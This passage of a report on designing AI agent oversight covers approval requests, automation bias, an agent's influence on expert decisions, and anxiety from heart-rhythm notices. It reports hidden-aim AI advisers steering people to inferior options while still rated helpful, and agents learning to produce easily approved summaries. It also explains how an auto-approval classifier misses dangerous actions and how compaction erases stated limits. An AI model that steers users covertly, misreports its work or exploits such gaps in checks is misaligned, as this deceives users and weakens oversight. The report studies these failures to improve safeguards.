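| The user approved or refused every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model allowed some actions and the user decided the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user set rules in advance, including "ask me" | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People who saw every request blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, far more than Anthropic's testers did. In the earlier $200 example, asking was worthwhile if the user caught more than 25% of mistakes, so asking these people would have been worthwhile. It may have helped them that the requests were in plain language, that there were only 18, and that more than a third of the actions were unrequested, which gave people a reason to keep checking.

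The people in this group may also have wanted some of the actions they let through. 30 of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the actions.

Reducing the number of approval requests did not make people visibly more careful. The model passed users all seven actions they hadn't asked for, and they approved 46% of them, compared with 40% when users were asked about every action. A day of 18 actions may be too short to tire anyone. But the result suggests that an automated check protects people more reliably by blocking a bad action than by asking them about it.

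The people who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that those rules sent back to them. Yan concludes that "ask" only postpones the decision, so it is not a neutral compromise between allowing and forbidding. The study can't show why this group approved more. It was also a simulation without real consequences, and some people joined this group after random assignment had ended. Still, people felt just as much in control with these rules as with the other two designs, so a designer can't rely on users to notice that their protection is weak.

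### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets these differences as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

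That is plausible, but users who no longer refuse actions in advance can only correct them by interrupting, so interruptions might rise even if users watched no more closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, concludes from the same data that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Neither figure shows how many mistakes the users caught.

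Watching is also a poor strategy for a background agent, because the user may be asleep or in a meeting, so the agent's own decision to stop and ask matters more. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which may reduce this benefit.

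### How the automated check works

Auto mode first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, block it or require the agent to ask for approval. Most file reads, and most edits inside the project folder, then go ahead without further checks. Nearly everything else goes to a second model, the classifier. By default, the classifier blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside services, changing shared systems and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session.

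The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. It checks each action quickly, then takes a slower second look at any it would block. In the March tests, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but more of the dangerous actions also got through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

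Some decisions always stay with a person. Claude Code still asks about anything the user has marked "ask", and about tools that require the user's input. No standing permission can approve a command that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. To send code or secrets somewhere external, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

When the classifier blocks something, Claude usually looks for a safer route, and the user can retry the blocked action from a list. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In a session where nobody can answer, the blocked action doesn't run and Claude continues with the rest of its work. In March, Claude Code ended such sessions instead. Continuing is probably better for a background agent, provided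 the user later learns what it left undone.

The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". But it finds those limits by rereading the conversation each time, so compaction can erase them, as it erased Summer Yue's instruction to wait. Anthropic recommends a stored rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, although its published data covers only Claude Code. A check that can detect a leaked password may not be able to predict whether someone would rather move a meeting or a dentist appointment. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. An agent for personal tasks could use a similar check to block clearly harmful actions, and ask the user only about preferences and the fixed categories of action that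 always need a person's approval.

### Writing a request that people can judge

The evidence for how to write the remaining requests is uneven, and none of these studies tested the following steps together.

Where possible, the agent should ask once about a plan rather than about each step. Users push back on plans, and a plan would reveal many of the problems that developers most often step in to fix. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked, compared with 34% for risky commands. But Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans, so we can only infer that people would catch more of them there. They might overlook one bad step among fifteen harmless ones. The agent should therefore put any hard-to-undo step at the top of the plan, and ask again before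 it departs from the plan.

A request for approval should state what the action will do, and some evidence supports this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 incident reports to requests that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact code changes were less likely to let through four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, though this finding is only a correlation. Plain language is not enough by itself, since Yan's participants were given plain-language requests and still approved 40% of the unrequested actions.

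An approval request should show whether the user can undo the action. This recommendation is an inference from the expected-value rule, because a mistake that is hard to undo deserves more of the user's attention. The software should also take facts such as the price and the recipient from the action itself, because if the agent is wrong about what it is about to do, its own summary will probably contain the same error.

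Two further steps are also inferences. Each request should cover only one thing, so that a "yes" can't be taken to include something the user didn't mean to approve, as happened when the classifier misread consent. Requests should also offer real alternatives. Users may feel that refusing a single command leaves the work stuck, whereas the plan-approval screen lets them ask for changes. That may partly explain why people reject plans so much more often than single commands.

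### When nobody answers

Every request needs a deadline and a stated outcome if the deadline passes. These rules are design reasoning rather than tested findings:

| Situation | What the agent does at the deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting does little harm | Leaves things as they are and puts the question in the next summary | A shop offers a discount on a yearly subscription |
| Waiting does harm, and the user has agreed to a fallback | Takes the fallback | It orders a week's supply of the usual tablets |
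| The action always needs a person's decision | Does not act, and hands the matter over if the user has agreed to that | A second drug may clash with the user's tablet |
| The action is easy to undo, and the user has seen the notice | Acts after a short countdown, unless the user cancels | It moves a private reminder to another day |

Yan suggested the countdown but did not test it. The countdown should start only after the user has seen the message, because letting it run while the user is asleep amounts to acting without asking.

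An approval should have a time limit too. If the user agrees on Thursday to a price the agent quoted on Monday, the agent should check the price before ordering and ask again if it has risen.

### One request rewritten

Suppose the dentist appointment clashes with Thursday's team meeting, and the agent sends this on Wednesday morning:

> Allow calendar.update_event and mail.send (8 recipients)? Allow / Deny

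The user can't tell which event will change, what the email will say or what happens if they refuse. A better version would be:

> Your dentist appointment clashes with Thursday's 2 p.m. team meeting. Shall I move the meeting to Friday at 10 a.m., when all eight colleagues look free? They will get an email immediately. I can move the meeting back, but I can't unsend the email.
>
> Move the meeting / Ask the dentist for another time / Leave both
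>
> If you don't answer by 5 p.m. today, I'll leave both as they are and mention the clash in your evening summary.

This combines two technical steps into one decision about the user's day. Leaving both in place is the right default because, in the earlier figures, moving the meeting without asking was worse than doing nothing. The new version takes several times as long to read, so it will work only if the agent sends few such requests.

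## Preventing users from trusting the agent too much

A clear request helps the user judge the agent's proposal, but they may still accept a bad one because the agent made it. They may also stop looking for problems that the agent hasn't raised. Mosier and colleagues call the first mistake a commission error and the second an omission error. Their definition of automation bias appears in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring.

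A user who skips a meeting because the agent wrongly called it optional makes a commission error. An omission error occurs when the agent overlooks an email rescheduling a dentist appointment and the user misses the appointment because they no longer read their own mail. Omission errors are harder to prevent because the user has nothing in front of them to question.

### Following wrong advice

Doctors followed wrong advice from machines long before language models. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, describes a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

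Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects people from trusting AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

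| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference to accuracy when the suggestions were wrong, though even the very experienced readers then got most of the ratings wrong. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would have missed the effect of experience. Most users of a personal agent are closer to the inexperienced group on matters such as medicines and to the experienced group on their own plans.

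Language models can mislead doctors in the same way. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 points. About 70% of each group chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

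These experiments included far more errors than a good system makes. If the loss in the Pakistani trial came entirely from the three altered cases, it was about 28 points in each. A model that made such errors in 1 case in 20 would then lower doctors' overall performance by only 1.4 points. But people may be less alert to rare errors than to common ones. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when the machine has usually been reliable, they are multitasking and they are at the end of a shift. At least the first two conditions will often apply to a background agent's user.

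Studies closer to ordinary use have found less harm. In a crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists were less accurate after seeing the AI's advice in only 32 observations (0.6%), and improvements were more common. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in working clinics. The researchers could not reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, so the doctors were probably not copying its assessments wholesale. Comparing notes could still miss an occasional serious mistake.

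People can also trust human advice too much. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Reminding users that the agent is a machine may therefore do little to stop them from trusting it too much.

### Missing what the agent did not mention

The best direct evidence of omission errors comes from a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, who read the same 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI prompts and 39% with them. The absence of a prompt on these cancers seems to have made readers less likely to notice them.

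Skill may not prevent users from trusting an agent too much. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. Six is a small group, but the best readers stand to lose the most accuracy by relying on a weaker tool.

However, a system can cause omission errors and still reduce the number of cancers missed overall. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). The small NHS study deliberately included many AI errors, so it shows how people respond when the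 AI misses a cancer, but it cannot be used to estimate how often such misses cause harm.

A person reading screening images still looks at every one, but an agent's user may never open the mail that the agent has sorted. An agent that ends its summary with "nothing else needs your attention" makes this worse by claiming more than it can know, and the same words about a symptom could delay treatment. The agent should instead say what it checked and what it couldn't check. For example, it might write that it read the work inbox but lost access to the personal one on Tuesday, which gives the user a specific reason to look there.

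### Loss of skill

People who rely on a machine might also become worse at the task without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied this in colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. At four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths, they compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

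The study can't establish that the 19 doctors lost any skill, although the result has received much attention as evidence of "deskilling". It was observational, so patients, seasons or working practices could have differed between the two periods. For instance, if the centres tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Doctors might also have searched less carefully because they had come to expect prompts, a habit they could probably reverse. Three months is also too short to show whether the fall lasted.

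Even if AI caused the whole 6-point fall in detection in procedures without it, patients could still benefit overall. Two randomised trials found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 14.4 and 8.8 percentage points. Overall detection would rise if doctors used AI in more than 29% of procedures, assuming the larger gain, or 41%, assuming the smaller one. This comparison is rough because the three studies covered different patients.

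Users of a personal agent need to maintain only some of the skills it takes over. They don't need to practise filing newsletters, but a user who has let the agent handle refills for two years may not know when their tablets run out or which pharmacy holds the prescription, and will need to know both if the agent loses access to the account. It would be enough for the agent to keep those details on one page that the user can open without it.

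### Influence when either choice is reasonable

All the errors so far involve a right answer, but many of an agent's questions don't have one. In October 2026, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reported a trial of such decisions. The full paper, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, is *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

Fifty professionals trained in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme raised productivity, then recommend extending it to all farms or ending it. On the way, each had to make four analytical decisions. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, all of them defensible:

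- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield for each unit of operating cost
- adjust for differences in the farms' productivity levels, or compare their changes over time
- assess the programme for all member farms, or only for those enrolled
- weight farms by how much they produce, or count each one equally

According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. Participants didn't know this. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for that option, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other option.

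Participants chose the agent's side in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), reports that neither experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

The agent had less direct effect on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted the result by 17 points, which was not statistically significant, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss a real effect of that size. The four earlier decisions mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A user could similarly choose between three hotels without realising how much the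 agent had determined the outcome by selecting which three to show.

When participants explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A reviewer therefore couldn't tell from these explanations how much the agent had contributed. Participants who didn't mention it may still have known that it influenced them, because people who justify a choice usually give their reasons and not where they heard them, and participants remembered most of their decisions accurately.

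The trial measured the agent's influence on analysts' decisions, not their errors. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not in itself a mistake. Many analysts probably had no view beforehand, and in 77% of the decisions the agent gave its opinion before they had taken a position. Accepting a reasonable suggestion on a close question is often a sensible way to save time.

Participants with the agent also seem to have done better work. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The group without AI was small and not randomised, so the analysts may have differed in ability. Still, the gap is large enough that taking the agent away to protect people's independence would probably do more harm than good.

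The trial has other limitations. The researchers told the agent to take sides, used one task with synthetic data and registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People may hold more firmly to preferences about their own lives. But even without hidden instructions to take a side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If thousands of analysts used it, they might appear to agree independently when they had all followed the same model.

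Influence becomes harmful when the favoured option is worse for the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option, such as a product that locked the buyer into a subscription. These advisers raised preferences for inferior options by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. An agent that slightly favours its maker's commercial partners could therefore keep high ratings.

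### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them. They build on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does, the less its operator practises the task or follows what is happening. The operator then has to step in only for rare and difficult failures, and is least prepared to handle them.

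Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can arise without anyone intending it. Tired users quickly approve plans that read well. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the agent learns to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Users then become less careful, so their next approvals are even weaker evidence that the plans are good.

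Two recent studies support parts of the argument. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts, who more often broke the task down and examined the agent's output, completed less of the test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

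Both studies show that supervision can fail, but neither shows that it gets worse through use. The Polish colonoscopy study comes closer to showing this, but it has the problems already described. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

They also answer several objections. People might adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Better explanations and logs might help, but a tired user may not read them, and explanations can be wrong. Better-aligned agents might need less supervision, but if developers align agents using the approvals of inattentive users, the agents may learn the wrong behaviour.

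A harder objection is that good automation may be better than a tired person. Claude Code's automated check caught far more planted commands than its testers did. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians scored a median of 76% on complex written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In a later trial, doctors working with AI also failed to reliably beat AI alone (*AI Consilium*, 2026). Models have improved much since GPT-4, so on questions with a checkable answer, a person's review may now often add nothing or make the result worse.

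Users often can't tell whether an automated system works well, so someone else has to test it. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers evaluated it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. A clinician who sees one patient at a time has little chance of discovering these error rates.

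The two positions are therefore compatible for most of an agent's work. Developers should use automated checks for errors that a machine can detect, and test those checks on many cases instead of relying on each user to notice failures. The user's judgement is still essential where the answer depends on what the user wants. The coin-flip trial is most worrying for these decisions, because no check can flag a choice as wrong when either option is reasonable.

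### What tests of the remedies found

**Forming a view first.** Many researchers recommend that people record their own answer before they see the machine's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and Chen) tested the order with 70 clinicians. Accuracy was 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first, 82% for those who gave their own first, and 75% for those with only the usual resources. Both AI groups also received a summary comparing their opinion with the AI's. Giving their own opinion first did not make clinicians more accurate, but the trial measured overall accuracy, not whether they resisted wrong advice.

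In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how often physicians resisted wrong AI advice. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered questions, saw an AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 65% of the time. Every physician answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without this step, but it clearly wasn't enough to stop them from adopting the AI's errors.

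**Explanations and sources.** The same study shows that sources can both help and harm. Physicians who were wrong adopted the AI's correct answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% if they didn't. But when the AI was wrong, only 8 of 23 physicians who had been right kept their answer if they thought a source supported the AI's, compared with 23 of 25 if they didn't. These numbers are small, and the study grouped physicians by their own ratings of the sources. *AI Consilium* also cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations didn't remove the harm from biased recommendations.

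Sources are still worth showing, since the AI was right more often when they supported its answer (93% against 66%). They are probably most useful when checking them is much easier than redoing the work. For example, if the agent says the dentist has moved an appointment, it can show the sentence from the dentist's email. A paragraph about why the agent considers the email reliable would take longer to read without giving the user anything to check.

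**Presenting both sides.** In the coin-flip trial, the agent made a good case for one option and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but they tested neither suggestion. Presenting both sides directly addresses how this agent influenced people, but it gives users more to read, and an agent can still favour one side through its choice of facts.

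**Displaying confidence.** None of these trials tested whether a confidence score helps people decide when to follow an agent. A score can help only if it is accurate. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested gave overconfident scores, which would encourage users to trust an agent too much. It is safer to show a count of past results, such as "you changed 6 of my last 40 suggestions about meetings".

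**Forced pauses.** Mitchell and colleagues propose interrupting users at important moments to ask questions such as what evidence would change their mind. They don't test this, and they mention early evidence that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were already making an effort but collected the wrong evidence. A countdown that delays the "approve" button would have given them more time without telling them what to look for. It seems better to name one specific thing to check, and only when a mistake would be serious.

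**Training and responsibility.** All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI, and the faulty recommendations still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so training may still have reduced the harm. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, summarises older experiments in flight simulators. People who learned about automation bias and were told to verify the system did better than a control group, and making people responsible for their accuracy also helped. Two-person crews were as susceptible as individuals, so adding another reviewer who sees the same advice isn't a dependable remedy. A consumer product can't require 20 hours of training, but when a user is about to rely on something important, it can briefly remind them to verify it.

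### Choosing remedies for one decision

In the earlier example of a team meeting that clashes with a dentist appointment, the rewritten request began, "Shall I move the meeting to Friday at 10 a.m.?" The request was clear and offered alternatives, but it put the agent's preferred solution first.

That could matter a great deal. The earlier calculation assumed that users who didn't want the meeting moved would refuse 90% of the time, which made asking worth $11.40. Suppose the agent's proposal instead persuaded 60% of them to give up their preference, the rate at which analysts switched sides in the coin-flip trial. Only 40% would refuse, and asking would be worth just 90 cents. People probably know their own minds better about a dentist appointment than about how to weight farms, so the real fall should be smaller. But a neutral question costs very little more:

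> Your dentist appointment clashes with Thursday's 2 p.m. team meeting. Which would you rather keep?
>
> **Keep the dentist:** I'll move the meeting to Friday at 10 a.m. Eight colleagues will have to rearrange their schedules.
>
> **Keep the meeting:** I'll ask the dentist for another time. The next free appointment is in three weeks.
>
> **Leave both for now.**
>
> I checked your work calendar but can't see your family calendar. If you don't answer by 5 p.m. today, I'll leave both as they are and mention the clash in your evening summary.

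In this version, the agent asks for the user's view before giving its own, and states the main drawback of each change. The note about the family calendar guards against an omission error, because the user might otherwise assume that Friday is free. The agent doesn't display its 70% estimate of what the user wants, since the user is the better judge of that. It also doesn't force a pause, because a minute's delay would add no information. The agent can give a recommendation if the user asks for one.

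The agent should be more direct when a question has a right answer that it is more likely than the user to know. If the user is about to accept a meeting in Leeds that starts ten minutes after another ends in London, the agent should say that they can't attend both and show the two times. Presenting a case for each side would make the mistake easier to miss.

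## Reporting health findings without feeding anxiety or false reassurance

A raised pulse is harder to report than a clash between two meetings, because usually neither the agent nor the user knows whether the reading means anything. A message about it can frighten a healthy user or, if it is reassuring, persuade a sick one not to seek care. Softer wording reduces the fear but can increase false reassurance, so a designer has to consider the two harms together.

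### How health anxiety sustains itself

Suppose the user's pulse is usually about 65 in the evening, and one night the watch shows 82. The user takes this as a sign of heart trouble, checks several more times and asks the agent whether it is serious. The agent replies that 82 is within the normal range. The user feels relieved, which makes them more likely to check the next time they feel worried. Worry can also raise the pulse, so later readings may worry the user further.

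Checking also stops people from learning that they were safe without it. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains this through exposure therapy, in which patients face something they fear without their usual rituals and find that the disaster they expected doesn't happen. Reassurance ends the uncertainty before they can find this out.

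Friends and relatives eventually get tired of answering a patient's repeated question. When they keep answering, the patient's symptoms often get worse and treatment often works less well. A chatbot can answer immediately at any hour, and users can rephrase the question until the answer addresses their exact fear. Zaboski and colleagues infer that this could sustain the cycle of seeking reassurance, but acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with learning. Their argument is also strongest for obsessive-compulsive disorder, so applying it to ordinary health worries is an extrapolation.

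An always-on agent could contribute at each step:

| Step | What the agent might do | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user notices a reading | Monitor constantly and mention small changes | Wearable users monitor their symptoms more, but the device may not be the cause |
| The user sees it as a threat | Send an ambiguous notice, such as "unusual heart activity" | Some people report anxiety after rhythm notices; the effect of ambiguity is inferred |
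| The user seeks reassurance | Answer as often as the user asks | Some patients report using chatbots this way |
| Relief encourages more checking | Offer fresh reassurance each time | Inferred from research on reassurance by people |

### Searching for symptoms online

People looked up their symptoms online long before they had chatbots, and researchers call the harmful form of this habit cyberchondria. *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum* (Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 25 studies and found broad agreement that cyberchondria is linked to anxiety and may work as a safety behaviour, something people do to feel safer. But researchers know little about the exact mechanism.

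*Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* cites a pooled correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety. This strong correlation doesn't show that searching makes people anxious, since anxious people also have more reason to search. Part of it may also come from the paper's definition of cyberchondria as excessive searching accompanied by greater distress or health anxiety, which excludes people who search constantly but calmly.

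*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* surveyed patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic. Some reported repeatedly asking chatbots whether bodily symptoms could mean a severe illness, and one asked whether swollen lymph nodes could be cancer. Others used chatbots for relaxation exercises or to get through panic attacks, which might help them. The patients were surveyed only once, so the study can't show whether the chatbots left them more or less anxious in the long run.

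### How people react to heart-rhythm notices

The evidence on smartwatches mostly concerns atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. In *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024), a team led by Lindsey Rosman compared 83 patients with atrial fibrillation who used a wearable with 89 who didn't. The users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and more concerned about their treatment. They also had more heart tests and more ablations, procedures that destroy small areas of heart tissue to restore a normal rhythm. One in five wearable users felt intense fear and anxiety in response to irregular-rhythm notices, according to UNC School of Medicine's *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety*.

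Rosman's study was retrospective, and people who already worried about their hearts, or had worse symptoms, may have been more likely to buy a watch. All the patients knew they had the condition, so healthy users may react differently. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use*, a larger study of 16,320 patients, also found that wearable users received more care, while their pulse rates were similar to those of non-users. It matched the two groups on recorded characteristics, but they may still have differed in how anxious they were to begin with.

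Notices can also worry people without a diagnosis. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* followed up participants in a large study who had received an irregular-rhythm notice. Of the 76 people assessed, 32 reported anxiety about the notices. Of the 59 participants who sent in heart tracings (ECGs), 52 had a normal rhythm. The original notices may still have been correct, because atrial fibrillation can come and go.

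*False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023) used a better method to identify false alerts. Stroke survivors wore a smartwatch and an ECG patch at the same time for 14 days. Of the 15 who received alerts, 10 had no atrial fibrillation on the patch. Compared with people who received no alerts, these 10 did not become significantly more anxious, but they rated their physical health lower and felt less confident about managing their symptoms. The declines were larger in the five people who received more than two false alerts, one of whom received 13.

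This is weak evidence that the alerts caused the decline, because it involves only ten people and isn't adjusted for other differences between the groups. Other irregular heartbeats also triggered some of the false alerts, and may have made people feel unwell. The researchers later reanalysed the recordings with better software and reduced the false alerts from 35 to 6. If a designer can reduce false alerts that much without losing true ones, it will probably help users more than any change in wording.

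Monitoring reassures some people. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, normal results made patients feel safe, although abnormal ones could cause anxiety. Patients in *Patient Perspectives on the “Future Patient” Telerehabilitation Program for Atrial Fibrillation* also valued being able to record their heart rhythm at home. One said of the monitor, "I missed it when they took it away from me." That could reflect a benefit or a growing dependence on reassurance, and it's hard to tell which from an interview.

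Some monitoring also improves health. *What's the best way to leverage 31 million days of ECG data?* (Johnson, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish trial that invited people aged 75 and 76 to record their heart rhythm twice a day for two weeks. Screening reduced a combined measure of strokes, other clots, bleeding and deaths. These people were much older than most smartwatch users and used a handheld ECG device, so the trial doesn't show that monitoring a healthy 40-year-old's pulse all year would help.

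### How often a rhythm notice is right

The Apple Heart Study, published by Perez, Mahaffey and colleagues (2019) as *Large-Scale Assessment of a Smartwatch to Identify Atrial Fibrillation*, tested Apple's irregular-pulse notices on people who had not reported having atrial fibrillation. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* gives the study's main results. Only 0.52% of 419,297 participants received a notice over a median of 117 days. The researchers posted ECG patches to people who had received a notice, and 34% of the 450 who returned a usable patch had atrial fibrillation.

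The same study also reports a positive predictive value of 84%, based on comparing notices with an ECG recorded at the same moment. The 34% is lower because it includes people whose irregular rhythm may have stopped before they put on the patch. Both figures come only from people who returned a patch, about a fifth of those who received a notice.

As with prescribing alerts, predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. The table below illustrates this with a hypothetical watch that notifies 90% of people with atrial fibrillation (90% sensitivity) and 1% of people without it (99% specificity).

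| Among 100,000 people | If 0.2% have the condition | If 5% have it |
|---|---|---|
| People with atrial fibrillation | 200 | 5,000 |
| True notices | 180 | 4,500 |
| False notices | 998 | 950 |
| Share of notices that are true | 15% | 83% |
| People with the condition who get no notice | 20 | 500 |

The same notice is probably wrong in the first group and probably right in the second. But getting no notice is also less reassuring in the second group, because the watch misses 25 times as many people there.

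In the Apple study, the patch confirmed atrial fibrillation in 35% of people aged 65 or over who wore it after a notice. That was almost the same as in the whole group, although the condition is more common at that age, possibly because older people also have more of the other irregular heartbeats that can trigger a false notice. Developers should therefore measure how often notices are right in each age group rather than rely on prevalence alone.

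Repeating a measurement can remove many false alarms. Apple's algorithm in the study normally checked the pulse for a minute every two hours. After an irregular reading, it checked every 15 minutes and notified the user only if five of six readings were irregular. In the illustrative low-risk group, a second test with the same accuracy would raise the share of true notices from 15% to 94% if its errors were independent of the first test's. But if the same loose strap or extra heartbeats made half of the false results recur, the share would rise only to about 25%.

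Requiring repeated readings also misses short episodes. Johnson and colleagues warn that these watches could give users a false sense of security, because nobody knows how much atrial fibrillation they miss. In a similar study of Fitbit devices, only 67.6% of people whose patch detected atrial fibrillation received a notice at the time. Everyone in that group had received an earlier notice, so the devices may do even worse for people with shorter episodes.

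### Chatbots that underestimate emergencies

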